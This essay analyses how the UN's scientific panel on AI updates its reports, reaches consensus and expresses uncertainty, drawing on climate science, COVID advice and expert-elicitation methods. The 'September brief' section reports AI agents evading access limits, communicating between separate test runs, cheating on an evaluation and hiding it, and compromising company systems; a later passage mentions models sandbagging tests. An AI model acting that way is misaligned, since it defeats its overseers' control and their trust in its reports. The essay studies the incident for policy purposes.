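Bengio and his co-authors published the Safety Report's first key update, *Capabilities and Risk Implications*, on 15 October 2025, saying that a single yearly publication could not keep pace with the field. The update attributed recent progress mainly to training models to reason step by step and letting them compute for longer before answering, and less to making them larger. It reassessed only the risks with substantial new evidence, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. A second update, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November.

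The publications could have been better spaced. Readers waited eight and a half months for the first update, then six weeks for the second and ten weeks for the next full edition. At a doubling time of 4.6 months, task lengths grow by a factor of about three and a half during the longest wait. Publishing the same three documents at even intervals would have kept every wait to about four months, with no extra writing.

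Medicine has worked on this problem for longer. A systematic review collects all the studies on one question, such as whether a drug works, by a method fixed in advance. Kaveh Shojania and colleagues followed 100 of them in *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (2007). Half showed signs of needing an update within five and a half years, and nearly a quarter within two. Seven were already out of date when they were published. In 2014 Julian Elliott and colleagues proposed "living" reviews, whose authors keep searching and add new studies as they appear. This takes a lot of work. One of the longest-running living reviews, on e-cigarettes as a way to stop smoking, had gone through 30 rounds of searching, leading to three new versions, when its authors described their experience in a 2024 article.

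Living reviews are also harder to apply to AI models than to drugs. A drug stays the same from one trial to the next, so reviewers can pool the results and become more certain. A company may have replaced an AI model twice before the second study of it appears, and the pooled results would then not describe any existing product. Living reviews would suit the panel better for questions about people and institutions, such as whether pupils learn more with an AI tutor, though the tutors keep changing too.

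Emergency advice during the COVID-19 pandemic was faster than any of this. The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) sometimes met more than once a week in March 2020. On 13 March its members noted that data reached the modellers five to seven days late, so the country probably had more cases than they had thought. On 16 March they believed that cases were doubling every five to six days. A week later they estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days. Both errors mattered because, by the formula for ageing evidence, cases roughly double during a six-day delay if the doubling time is five and a half days, but quadruple if it is three. Frequent meetings couldn't make up for late data. SAGE also didn't publish most of its early minutes until the end of May, so outside scientists could not check its reasoning while it still mattered.

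The WHO handled its treatment advice more openly. It published its guideline on COVID-19 drugs in successive versions, the first in September 2020, eleven weeks after researchers announced that the steroid dexamethasone had saved lives in a British trial. In November 2020 it advised against the antiviral remdesivir for patients in hospital. In 2022, after more trials, it recommended the drug for people with milder illness who were at high risk of getting worse. Each version was dated and listed what had changed, so doctors could see that the WHO had revised its advice, and why.

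In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed building updates into the panel's work through four standing working groups, on capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. Each group would meet every two weeks, publish a report and update it six months later, and write extra reports on urgent developments. If drafting took two months, the evidence on any subject would be at most eight months old, which means growth of 2.2 to 4 times instead of 3.3 to 8.

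That is a real gain, but it needs many people. Each group would have 15 to 20 experts, and a separate committee of 15 to 20 would combine their work into the annual report. Even if the groups' four chairs also count towards the committee, the proposal needs roughly 70 to 100 experts. The UN appointed 40, who also have other jobs. The annual report would also contain some of the oldest evidence, because the committee would have to merge the groups' texts and a council of governments would have to approve the result before readers saw it. So the proposal works best if ministers read the working groups' reports directly.

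The owners of live data pages, such as METR and Epoch AI, can add a new model within days, but they can also revise earlier figures. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for some recent models by up to 20%. The correction was good practice, but a panel that cites such a page should save a dated copy. These pages also cover only what somebody already measures, so a minister can't use their charts of test scores to assess unemployment or child safety.

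### The September brief

The Hugging Face incident was the first real test of whether the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could respond between annual reports. The agents' misbehaviour in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests ran from May to July 2026, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page for the panel's brief. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published reports on 26 August, and the panel's brief followed on 21 September.

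Most of the delay was therefore in the research. Outsiders heard nothing for about the first two months, then waited another six weeks for detailed evidence. The panel then needed only 26 days to produce its brief, which came 67 days after the disclosure. That is about half the shortest doubling time the panel had reported for task length. Forty people on several continents who have other jobs could hardly be expected to work much faster.

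The panel found that agents had got around limits on their access, communicated between test runs that were meant to be separate, and cheated on an evaluation and tried to hide it. They had also compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. Some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*.

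These facts were already public, largely through accounts from the companies involved. The panel added context from wider research and explained what kind of failure they were. In passages that Common Dreams quotes, the panel distinguished a system that makes a mistake from one whose actions consistently serve a goal its user doesn't want. It classed the incident as the second kind. Better planning and problem-solving help with mistakes, but can make a system more effective at pursuing a wrong goal. The panel also found that several layers of protection had failed at once, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

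The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defined loss of control as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It separated what had happened from what might happen with more capable agents, and gave no probability or date for a severe case. The panel said this uncertainty is not evidence that such systems will stay controllable. That is correct, but the uncertainty isn't evidence that they won't, either.

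Speed affected the choice of subject. In July the panel had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as likely topics for briefs, but its first brief covered none of them. Tucker and colleagues asked why, of all possible incidents, the panel had begun with this one. The panel had said it would write about pressing issues as they arose, and few issues that summer were more pressing. But if every brief responds to a news story, slow harms will have to wait for the annual report, and readers may think that spectacular incidents are typical.

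The same critics found the panel's language inconsistent. The panel said that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were only shorthand for observable behaviour, but elsewhere in the brief it compared the agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning in human psychology and wrote that some agents "willingly" gave up their reward for the benefit of the group. The critics went too far when they called it well known that such systems have no intentions at all, because philosophers still argue about what an intention is. But they were right about the inconsistency, and an outside reader could probably have spotted it in an afternoon. Other signs of haste are trivial, such as a sentence printed twice within one quotation in the press release, an error that Common Dreams copied.

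The brief did reach its audience at a useful moment. On the day it came out, Guterres strongly supported it and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, dpa-AFX reported. The same day, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction. The brief probably had little influence on that declaration, because diplomats normally settle such texts in advance and few of them can have read the brief in time. It may have more effect on the negotiations that follow.

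The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has said it will post updated versions of the brief at the same link and keep the earlier ones available. It could then publish quickly and incorporate outside experts' criticism afterwards, as the WHO did with its drug guideline. So far it has posted only the version of 21 September and has set no date for the next.

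## What agreement among panel members shows

When a panel publishes quickly, outsiders have little time to check its work, so a minister has to rely more on the fact that its members agreed. Forty people from 37 countries signed the UN panel's July report. How much their agreement should raise her confidence depends on what they agreed to and how they reached agreement.

### Kinds of agreement

"Consensus" can mean any of these:

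- Unanimity: every member accepts the statement.
- Majority: more than half accept it, which means at least 21 of forty. Some bodies ask for two thirds, or 27 of forty.
- Absence of objection: the chair circulates a text, and it stands unless somebody objects before a deadline.
- Broad consensus: most members accept most of the text, though nobody has fixed a number for either "most".

Absence of objection is the weakest form of agreement, because a member who hasn't read the chapter won't object to it either. The EU's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), a regulation on the experts who help enforce the AI Act, allows votes by this "silence procedure". For the UN panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had proposed an advisory council that would approve the report by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. Its reason was that AI raises a broader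 range of issues than any traditional scientific panel has handled.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI settled on broad consensus. It wrote at the front of its report that "no member is expected to endorse every single point", and called the agreement broad "but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". The panel gave no threshold for consensus and published no votes, so a reader can't tell whether all forty members supported a given sentence or only twenty-five.

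A group can also accept a statement together even though its members' beliefs differ, a distinction Mike Hulme describes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, a chapter on the climate panel. For example, forty people can all accept that AI "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" even if one of them puts the chance at 1% and another at 50%.

Agreement within a panel also doesn't show that the wider field agrees. Measuring that requires surveying researchers or counting published papers, and climate researchers have done both. The UN panel cited one such survey, which asked economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters about AI's economic effects. The panel noted that they disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less about how fast AI would advance. At the launch, co-chair Yoshua Bengio told reporters nearly the opposite, saying that economists typically reach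 different conclusions because they expect AI to develop differently. If a co-chair can describe the experts' disagreement so differently from his own report, the forty signatures are a poor guide to what researchers outside the panel believe.

### From agreement to truth

Agreement among experts is a reasonable basis for thinking a claim is probably true if the experts are competent on the question, judge it independently, share the relevant evidence, and were not selected for their views.

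Competence here means being right more often than chance, and it varies with the subject. An expert on computer vision may know no more about youth employment than a minister does. Maria Ressa said at the launch that she had learned a lot from Leslie Teo, an economist from Singapore who had gone through much of the material with the members.

Help of that kind makes members more competent but less independent. Those who simply relied on Teo would be like Goldman's followers, whose agreement adds no evidence. Ressa also said the members had never worked together before their appointment in February, so their first opinions were probably fairly independent. Those would have been the most useful to count, but the panel hasn't published them.

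Sharing the evidence has a similar drawback. It can keep members from agreeing only because none of them has seen an important study, but it can also lead them all to the same mistake if a study is misleading. This risk is especially high with AI, because companies supply much of the evidence and some models behave differently when they detect a test. If a model deliberately underperformed on a test, forty members who had all read the same results couldn't correct one another.

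The way a panel is selected can produce agreement without any evidence. A panel made up only of people who already think AI is dangerous will agree that it is. The UN's published selection criteria don't mention opinions, but people who think the subject is overblown may be less likely to apply.

Hulme reports a similar list from the philosopher Boaz Miller, who adds that the parties should share standards of evidence and that different lines of evidence should converge. Miller also wants the parties to be socially diverse. The UN panel does well on diversity but probably less well on shared standards. Bengio told reporters that economists traditionally wait for strong data, that studies of AI and jobs take a year or two, and that such caution might not suit a field moving this fast. An economist on the panel could reasonably reply that waiting for strong data makes the studies worth citing.

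### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet analyzed majority voting on yes-or-no questions. If each member of a group has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member. Its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

Take forty members who are each right 60% of the time. The chance that at least 21 of them are right is the sum, for *k* from 21 to 40, of

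C(40, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(40−*k*),

where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of forty. The sum comes to about 87%. The members tie about 6% of the time, and a majority is wrong about 7% of the time. The result depends heavily on competence. If each member were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right in just 7% of cases.

Now let the members' errors be related. A correlation of 0 between two members' judgments means that one person's mistake tells us nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, the forty members are worth roughly

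40 / (1 + 39 × 0.3) ≈ 3

independent ones. A majority of three such members is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. That is only five percentage points better than asking one member.

This second step is an approximation, because the formula for the effective number comes from the statistics of averages, and the true figure for a majority vote depends on why the errors are related. If all forty members follow the same influential paper on 30% of questions, the paper is right 60% of the time, and members judge alone on the rest, the correlation is 0.3 and the majority is right about 79% of the time. The average accuracy of 60% and the correlation of about 0.3 would be the same if each member had an 87% chance of being right on half the questions, where the evidence is good, and a 33% chance on the other half, where it is misleading. But the majority would then be almost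 always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second, so the panel would be less reliable than one member answering alone.

| How the members' errors are related | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 87% |
| All follow one paper on 30% of questions | 79% |
| Approximation with three independent members | 65% |
| Misleading evidence on half the questions | 50% |

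Nobody has measured the correlation among the UN panel's members, and 0.3 is only an illustration. But unanimity still needs an explanation. Forty independent members who are each right 60% of the time would all be right together about once in 750 million questions. If forty real experts agree completely, either the question was much easier than the 60% figure implies or they didn't judge it separately, and the minister can't tell which from their agreement alone.

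### Whether consensus makes reports too cautious

Critics of the climate panel have also argued that a text everyone must agree on ends up too mild. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues wrote in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that governments had come to need a full exploration of uncertainty more than they needed consensus.

Their main example was sea level. In 2007 the climate panel projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. That range left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would flow into the ocean faster and faster, because the models couldn't reproduce the rapid changes scientists had recently observed there. According to the extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, the top of the range was lower than in the panel's previous report. A hurried reader would have concluded that the danger had shrunk, although West Antarctica holds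 enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. The panel mentioned the omission, but policymakers tend to remember the numbers without the caveats.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, collected comparisons of the climate panel's forecasts with later observations to look for a wider pattern. Sea level rose 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, compared with a forecast of less than 2. Arctic summer ice shrank faster than in any of the models, but temperature rose roughly as expected. They called the pattern "erring on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint and so require more evidence for dramatic claims than for dull ones.

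Brysse and colleagues also thought that scientists suffer more for a false alarm than for a missed one. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warm, no hole appeared, and American newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had a complete story. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for being too mild.

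Most of this evidence concerns scientists in general, and only part of it concerns consensus. The most direct testimony came from Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, who suggested in an interview that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than the figures in the report. This was one man's impression, but if he was right, the group published milder figures than its members believed.

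Several climate panel authors involved in the sea-level decision told interviewers that it was the best judgment possible with the information they had, and some of the newer estimates hadn't yet passed peer review. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter responding to Oppenheimer's article, accused him and his co-authors of "several misleading statements". Hulme notes that even in 2021 the climate panel had low confidence in whether, and how fast, Antarctic ice might add substantially to sea level. So the scientists had good reason not to print a precise figure in 2007. But they also considered and rejected labelling their range a probable lower bound, which would have required no new science.

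The evidence for a general bias is weaker than in the sea-level case. Brysse and colleagues relied on a few measures that others had already studied, and some of those studies used the same data. They had no assessments written without consensus for comparison. Oppenheimer was also one of their four authors, so the two papers aren't independent. Some of the climate panel's errors were overstatements. Its 1990 forecast of warming was too high, and its false date for the Himalayan glaciers was as dramatic as anything it has published. Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, blamed a reluctance among scientists that would exist even if nobody had to agree on a text. Brysse and colleagues suspected that the effect is stronger in groups, but said this needed more research.

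The climate panel's projections were good for temperature, where its models included the main processes, but too low for sea level, where the models lacked an important one. This record better supports a narrower claim, that a consensus text tends to leave a large effect out of its headline number when experts can't agree on how to estimate it. AI has many such effects, so the claim is still a serious warning for an AI panel.

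### The floor of the panel's concern

At the July launch, Ressa described the UN panel's report as the minimum on which all the members agreed. It was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", she said, according to the UN transcript. She explained that forty scientists who have to agree move towards middle positions, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She said everything in the report had passed this test.

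That rule is stricter than the one the panel printed. If no member has to endorse every point, the report can't be limited to what all of them accept. The National then reported that the panel had required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding, which many readers would take to mean agreement across the field. The minister would be wise to rely on the printed disclaimer, since it implies the least agreement.

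Members can agree on a risk and all overestimate it, so the report's findings don't set a floor on the real danger. A rule that excludes contested claims also excludes contested good news. Members can also agree more easily on vague claims than on precise ones. It is safer to say "There is no guarantee that agents will follow instructions" than to estimate how often they won't, but an estimate would be more informative to a minister.

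The panel printed contested claims, but usually without adopting them. It wrote that "some forecasters" expect AI's growing role in writing code to speed up progress. It also described an economic scenario in which output rises tenfold while labour's share of income falls from around 60% towards zero. Members can agree that someone has made such a forecast without believing it. Writing for Tech Policy Press, Tucker and colleagues accused the panel of presenting a "smoothed broad consensus". They quoted the disclaimer as if no member endorsed every point, when the panel had written only that no member was expected to. But they were right that the panel left out its members' own disagreements, although it reported several disputes among outside experts.

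The Hugging Face break-in and the outdated task lengths are weak evidence that consensus made the report too mild. The panel couldn't have assessed an incident that nobody had disclosed, and its task figures were low because the data were old.

### What a strict rule would leave out

If the panel had printed only what all forty members believed, it would probably have cut its discussion of self-improving AI first. The report covers the idea briefly, but it does state, without attributing the view to forecasters, that the field is ultimately heading towards self-improving systems. Bengio discussed the idea at much greater length at the launch. He said that AI systems already write most of the code for their successors, and that if they become as good as the best human researchers, each version could design a better one and progress could accelerate sharply. He said some people in the companies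 think this might be 18 months to two years away. He called himself agnostic on the timing but thought the scenario plausible enough to warn about.

Engineered pandemics would be another doubtful case. The panel wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. A strict rule might keep the first statement and leave out the question of how large the risk is, which a health minister most needs answered. The gradual loss of a shared sense of what is true would also be hard to include, because existing studies measure single moments and not the cumulative effect.

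None of these risks has a completed past case from which to estimate a probability, and some depend on how capable AI becomes. Researchers who disagree about that will disagree about the danger even if they have read the same papers. Dramatic subjects can still be included, though, and the panel stated as its own view that the risk of loss of control "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act. Military AI is missing for a different reason, since the founding resolution puts it outside the panel's remit.

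### Whether to drop the rule

Dropping the rule altogether would let these risks into the report with the panel's full authority, but its members would lose a check on one another. That check improves accuracy by only five points in the three-member approximation. It also stops one persuasive or stubborn member from putting a favourite theory into a document that goes to every government, a benefit not included in the jury theorem. A false alarm could also help those who want governments to do little, as a *Wall Street Journal* reporter quoted by Brysse and colleagues suggested after the Arctic ozone hole failed to appear in 1992.

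A panel doesn't need unanimity to be taken seriously. Courts decide cases by majority, and people still accept their rulings. In the IPCC's first report, in 1990, John Houghton admitted that he and his colleagues had been unable to accommodate a minority of opinions, but he still called the result authoritative. A panel that bases its authority on complete agreement is easier to attack, because a critic has to find only one dissenter.

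The panel would do better to keep requiring broad agreement for claims it makes in its own voice, but not for mentioning a risk at all. A risk that only ten members take seriously could still deserve a page, provided the panel makes clear that the other thirty are unconvinced. This would take more drafting time and produce more awkward headlines than the present rule, but it would be much less harmful than leaving ministers to learn of a possible catastrophe from a co-chair's remarks to reporters.

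Oppenheimer and colleagues also suggested that climate scientists write more short reports in small groups, perhaps as competing teams, and produce full consensus assessments no more than once a decade. A decade is far too long for AI, but competing teams would suit the UN panel's thematic briefs. Two groups of five members could study self-improving AI separately and exchange drafts only after both had finished. If they reached the same conclusion, their agreement would be better evidence than forty members signing a negotiated text, although the groups would still share many sources. If they disagreed, the minister would at least know which assumption to ask about.

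## How a panel can report disagreement and uncertainty

A minister who hears that experts disagree about AI still has to find out what they disagree about. A better data set may settle a disagreement between two economists who used different data, but no data will settle one that arises because they want different things for the country.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Some disputes are about what has happened and when. Employment has fallen among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors link the fall to the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the decline began in 2022 before ChatGPT's release that November, with no clear break at the release in most occupations and states. If that is right, ChatGPT can't have started the decline, though it may have deepened it. Better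 employment records could settle the dispute.

Other disputes concern definitions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an AI system. Whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies depends on how one reads "or". It doesn't qualify if people have to fail at all three, because they did stop the agents, but it does if failing at one is enough, because the limits on the agents' access didn't hold. People who agree on every fact of the incident can therefore disagree about whether it was a loss of control, and the panel could settle that dispute by rewording its definition.

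Forecasters can look at the same figures for today's economy and still disagree about how to extrapolate from them. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed economic forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% in ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. The forecasters assume different things about how fast firms will adopt AI and how much new work will appear for people. The outcome will probably be known too late to help the minister, but a panel can tell her which early signs would favour which forecast.

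Finally, people may disagree about values. Anyone can download and adapt an open-weight AI model. The UN panel noted that this lets countries keep sensitive data at home and use a model that nobody can take away, but that the producer can't monitor or stop misuse. Two ministers could accept both points and still disagree about whether companies should release such models, because one cares more about access and the other about misuse. A panel can describe that choice but has no scientific way of making it.

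Most disputes mix these kinds. Asking each side what finding would change its mind can help tell them apart. If both sides name the same measurement, they disagree about an observation, and someone should make that measurement.

### The climate panel's two scales

The climate panel has the best-developed vocabulary for uncertainty. Since 2010 its authors have used guidance by Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues, which has two scales for two kinds of uncertainty. A scientist tossing a fair coin knows that the chance of heads is 50%, but if the coin is bent and she has never tossed it, she has no good grounds for any figure. Saying only that a coin "may come up heads" doesn't distinguish the two cases.

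The confidence scale describes how well supported a finding is, not how probable it is. Authors rate the evidence for the finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to judge their confidence on five levels, from very low to very high. More evidence and more agreement should raise confidence, but no formula sets the level, so two teams may assign different levels to the same pair of ratings.

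The likelihood scale does express probability, and authors normally use it only when their confidence is high:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | above 99% |
| Very likely | above 90% |
| Likely | above 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | below 33% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | below 1% |

The UN panel's preliminary report has no such scale. It says national security considerations "will likely restrict access" to the most powerful models, but a reader can't tell whether "likely" means 60% or 95%. The "may" in its warning of catastrophic outcomes is even vaguer.

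The climate panel's method would have forced some useful distinctions. The finding that computing power is concentrated in the United States would probably be rated as having robust evidence and high agreement. For a severe loss of control, the evidence is limited and agreement is low, so the finding would get a low confidence rating and no likelihood. The minister would then know that the probability is unknown. Without the rating, she might take the missing number as a sign that the risk is small.

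### How readers misread the words

A scale only works if readers understand the words as the authors do. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested this on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, who read 13 sentences based on the climate panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the report's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also open the official table at any time. Two other groups saw a range of percentages printed beside each term, one with the official ranges and the other with narrower ones.

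| Term | Official range | Median estimate, words only | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted the extreme terms as less extreme than intended. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Access to the table barely helped. Only 6% of readers who had it gave a range for "very likely" that fell entirely within the official range, compared with 3% of those without it. Including numbers in the sentence worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%.

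The figures for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" may overstate the problem. To get enough sentences with these terms, Budescu and colleagues rewrote four, and three became double negatives, such as one saying that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. Some readers probably lost track of the negatives. The other obvious weakness was that all the volunteers came from one American university town.

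*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study that addressed the second weakness by collecting almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. People in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the authors had intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% read the terms as intended. That rose to 40% when the numbers were printed next to the terms, so most people still misread them. Perhaps some were giving their own opinion of the climate instead of the authors'.

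Budescu also suggested moving the official boundaries to match how people ordinarily use the words. In Australian and British samples, this raised the match between the two from 26% to around 40%. Part of that gain comes from widening the ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely", since a wider range covers more people's interpretations. Wider ranges would also make it harder for a panel to distinguish an 80% risk from a 95% one in words. His proposal to print a range with every term, and to narrow it where the evidence allows, does not have this drawback.

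AI panels should be particularly careful with "unlikely", because many of the risks they write about have low probabilities but would cause severe harm. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 people for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one, 481 British residents imagined a scientist at a round table who called a temperature rise either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". They took both to mean a chance of about 20%, but 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". A panel that calls an engineered pandemic unlikely could therefore make readers think its members are divided, even if they all agree on the probability. When Juanchich and colleagues used "10–33%" instead of words, readers inferred about as much agreement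 as they did from "a small probability".

None of these experiments tested ministers or their advisers, who may have more practice with such language. Still, printing the percentages takes a panel almost no effort.

### Asking experts separately

To report a range, a panel must first collect estimates from its members, preferably before the most confident of them has spoken. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method for this in the 1950s. A coordinator sends every expert the same questions, which they answer alone and anonymously. The coordinator then sends back a summary, usually the median and the spread, with the reasons people gave for extreme answers. The experts revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats for a few rounds.

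In an early trial of the Delphi method that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers differed by a factor of a hundred and their last by a factor of two or three. This convergence may not mean the answers became more accurate, because people who see a median tend to move towards it whether or not it is right. A panel using Delphi should therefore publish the first round as well as the last.

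Roger Cooke, an American mathematician, instead tested the experts. In his method, each expert first answers perhaps ten or twenty questions to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. For each quantity, the expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert is well calibrated, then over twenty questions the truth should fall below the low value about once, between the low and middle values about nine times, between the middle and high values about nine times, and above the high value about once.

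Suppose Ana's counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1, and Ben's are 6, 3, 4 and 7. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that an expert whose ranges were accurate would do at least this badly by chance. Ana's score is about 0.83. Ben's is less than one in ten million, because his ranges were far too narrow. The method multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the ranges are, so that experts can't do well by giving extremely wide ranges. The products become the weights for combining the experts' answers to the questions the panel cares about. An expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight, so Ben's answers would not count.

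In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's method to estimate ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica, which the climate panel's models had failed to capture in 2007. They questioned 22 experts and concluded that the sea could plausibly rise by more than two metres by 2100 if warming was severe. A panel can thus get a usable range for a process that nobody can model yet, although the range is still based on opinion.

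Cooke's method suits AI in one way, because organisers can ask people in November to predict test scores or company revenues for May, then mark the answers when May comes. But skill at predicting next spring's test scores may be weak evidence of good judgment about catastrophes in 2060. The method also can't help with disputes over values, because there is no known answer to mark people against.

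### A figure nobody holds

Suppose twenty of a panel's forty members put the chance of some disaster at 5%, and the other twenty put it at 60%. The mean is

(20 × 5% + 20 × 60%) / 40 = 32.5%.

No member believes this figure, and all forty think it is badly wrong. It isn't even the only possible average. Averaging the odds geometrically, as some forecasters prefer, gives about 22%. The panel has several better ways to report the split:

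| What the panel prints | What the minister learns | What she could still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean: 32.5% | One number to put in a calculation | That the members roughly agree on it |
| Range: 5% to 60% | That the members are far apart | That their views are spread evenly in between |
| Distribution: twenty at 5%, twenty at 60% | That there are two camps of equal size | Why they differ |
| Two positions with reasons | Which assumption divides them | How many hold each, unless the panel adds it |

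The panel might state the two positions this way: "Twenty members put the risk at 5% because they expect companies to keep requiring human approval of AI agents' actions. Twenty put it at 60% because they expect companies to drop that requirement within a few years." The minister can then ask whether companies are dropping the requirement, and perhaps pass a law on it.

The mean is useful when a decision can't wait. Suppose a safeguard costs 20 million and would prevent a loss of 100 million. If the minister has to decide today and thinks each camp is equally likely to be right, she should use the mean, 32.5%. The expected loss without the safeguard is then 32.5 million, so she should buy it. But suppose a study could first show which camp was right. If it was the 5% camp, she would skip the safeguard and expect to lose 5 million, and if it was the 60% camp, she would pay the 20 million.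 Her average cost would be 12.5 million instead of 20 million, so the study would be worth up to 7.5 million to her. If the panel reported only the mean, she wouldn't know there was a disagreement to study.

Real splits over AI can be wider than this one. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, published a project in which eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics debated for eight weeks. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. The mean of those two figures is about 10%, more than eighty times the sceptics' median.

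### Dissent in the two AI panels

The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* gives Bengio the final decision on the Safety Report if the expert advisers fail to reach consensus. The advisers then see a near-final text, and any who still disagree may have their disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

One adviser, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, used this right in May 2024, in two notes at the end of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). He found the tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would think the outlook bleak whatever they did, which could weaken the report's influence on them. He also asked for more on education, democracy and the information people rely on, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. The notes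 are useful to readers, but neither disputes a finding.

Readers had to look in the main text for the scientific disputes. According to Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*, the report described differing opinions on the likelihood of mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control. Some experts thought a slowdown in progress was most likely, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible, according to techUK (2024), a British industry association. These two views are compatible, since an outcome can be possible without being the most likely one.

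Setting rival views side by side can also make them seem equally well supported when they aren't. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied coverage of global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002 and found that just over half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, long after most climate scientists had stopped doing so. Readers can't tell from "some experts think" whether three people hold a view or three thousand, so a panel that uses the phrase should add a number, or at least say which view most of the published research supports.

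The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has printed no notes of dissent, and the passages where it presents differing views side by side are uneven. The most ambitious of these lists economic forecasts, but the figures don't measure the same thing. The conservative estimate is a total productivity gain of under 1% over ten years, while the median from a large survey of experts is 1.2% a year, or nearly 13% over ten years. A hurried reader would think the two almost agree. The panel also describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution in the main text but as overall productivity growth in the footnote. If the footnote is right, AI's contribution would be smaller than 1.2%.

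The panel discussed the conflicting American and Danish job studies in three places, with different degrees of caution. In one, it treated the difference as evidence that institutions matter. In the economics chapter, it called the early evidence "mixed and institution-dependent". In the list of evidence gaps near the end, it wrote that research "does not allow a clear conclusion" about the shape of the effects. The last statement is the best supported, but many readers will stop before they reach it.

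The two results may not conflict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the Danish study alongside an American one, and neither study found a link between AI and overall employment. The report then says that employment in exposed American jobs fell for younger workers but held steady or rose for older ones. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) describes the same combination in American survey data, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that the payroll study that found the fall among 22-to-25-year-olds found no such fall among their experienced colleagues.

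If young workers in exposed jobs made up 2% of the workforce, a 15% fall in their employment would lower total employment by only 0.3%, which a national study could easily miss. To support its explanation, the UN panel needed Danish figures for the same age group in the same occupations, and it gave none. A fairer entry would have said that employment fell among young Americans in exposed jobs, though when the fall began is in dispute, and that neither country showed a visible effect on total employment. It would also have said that the panel suspected that institutions mattered, but that the cited studies hadn't tested this.

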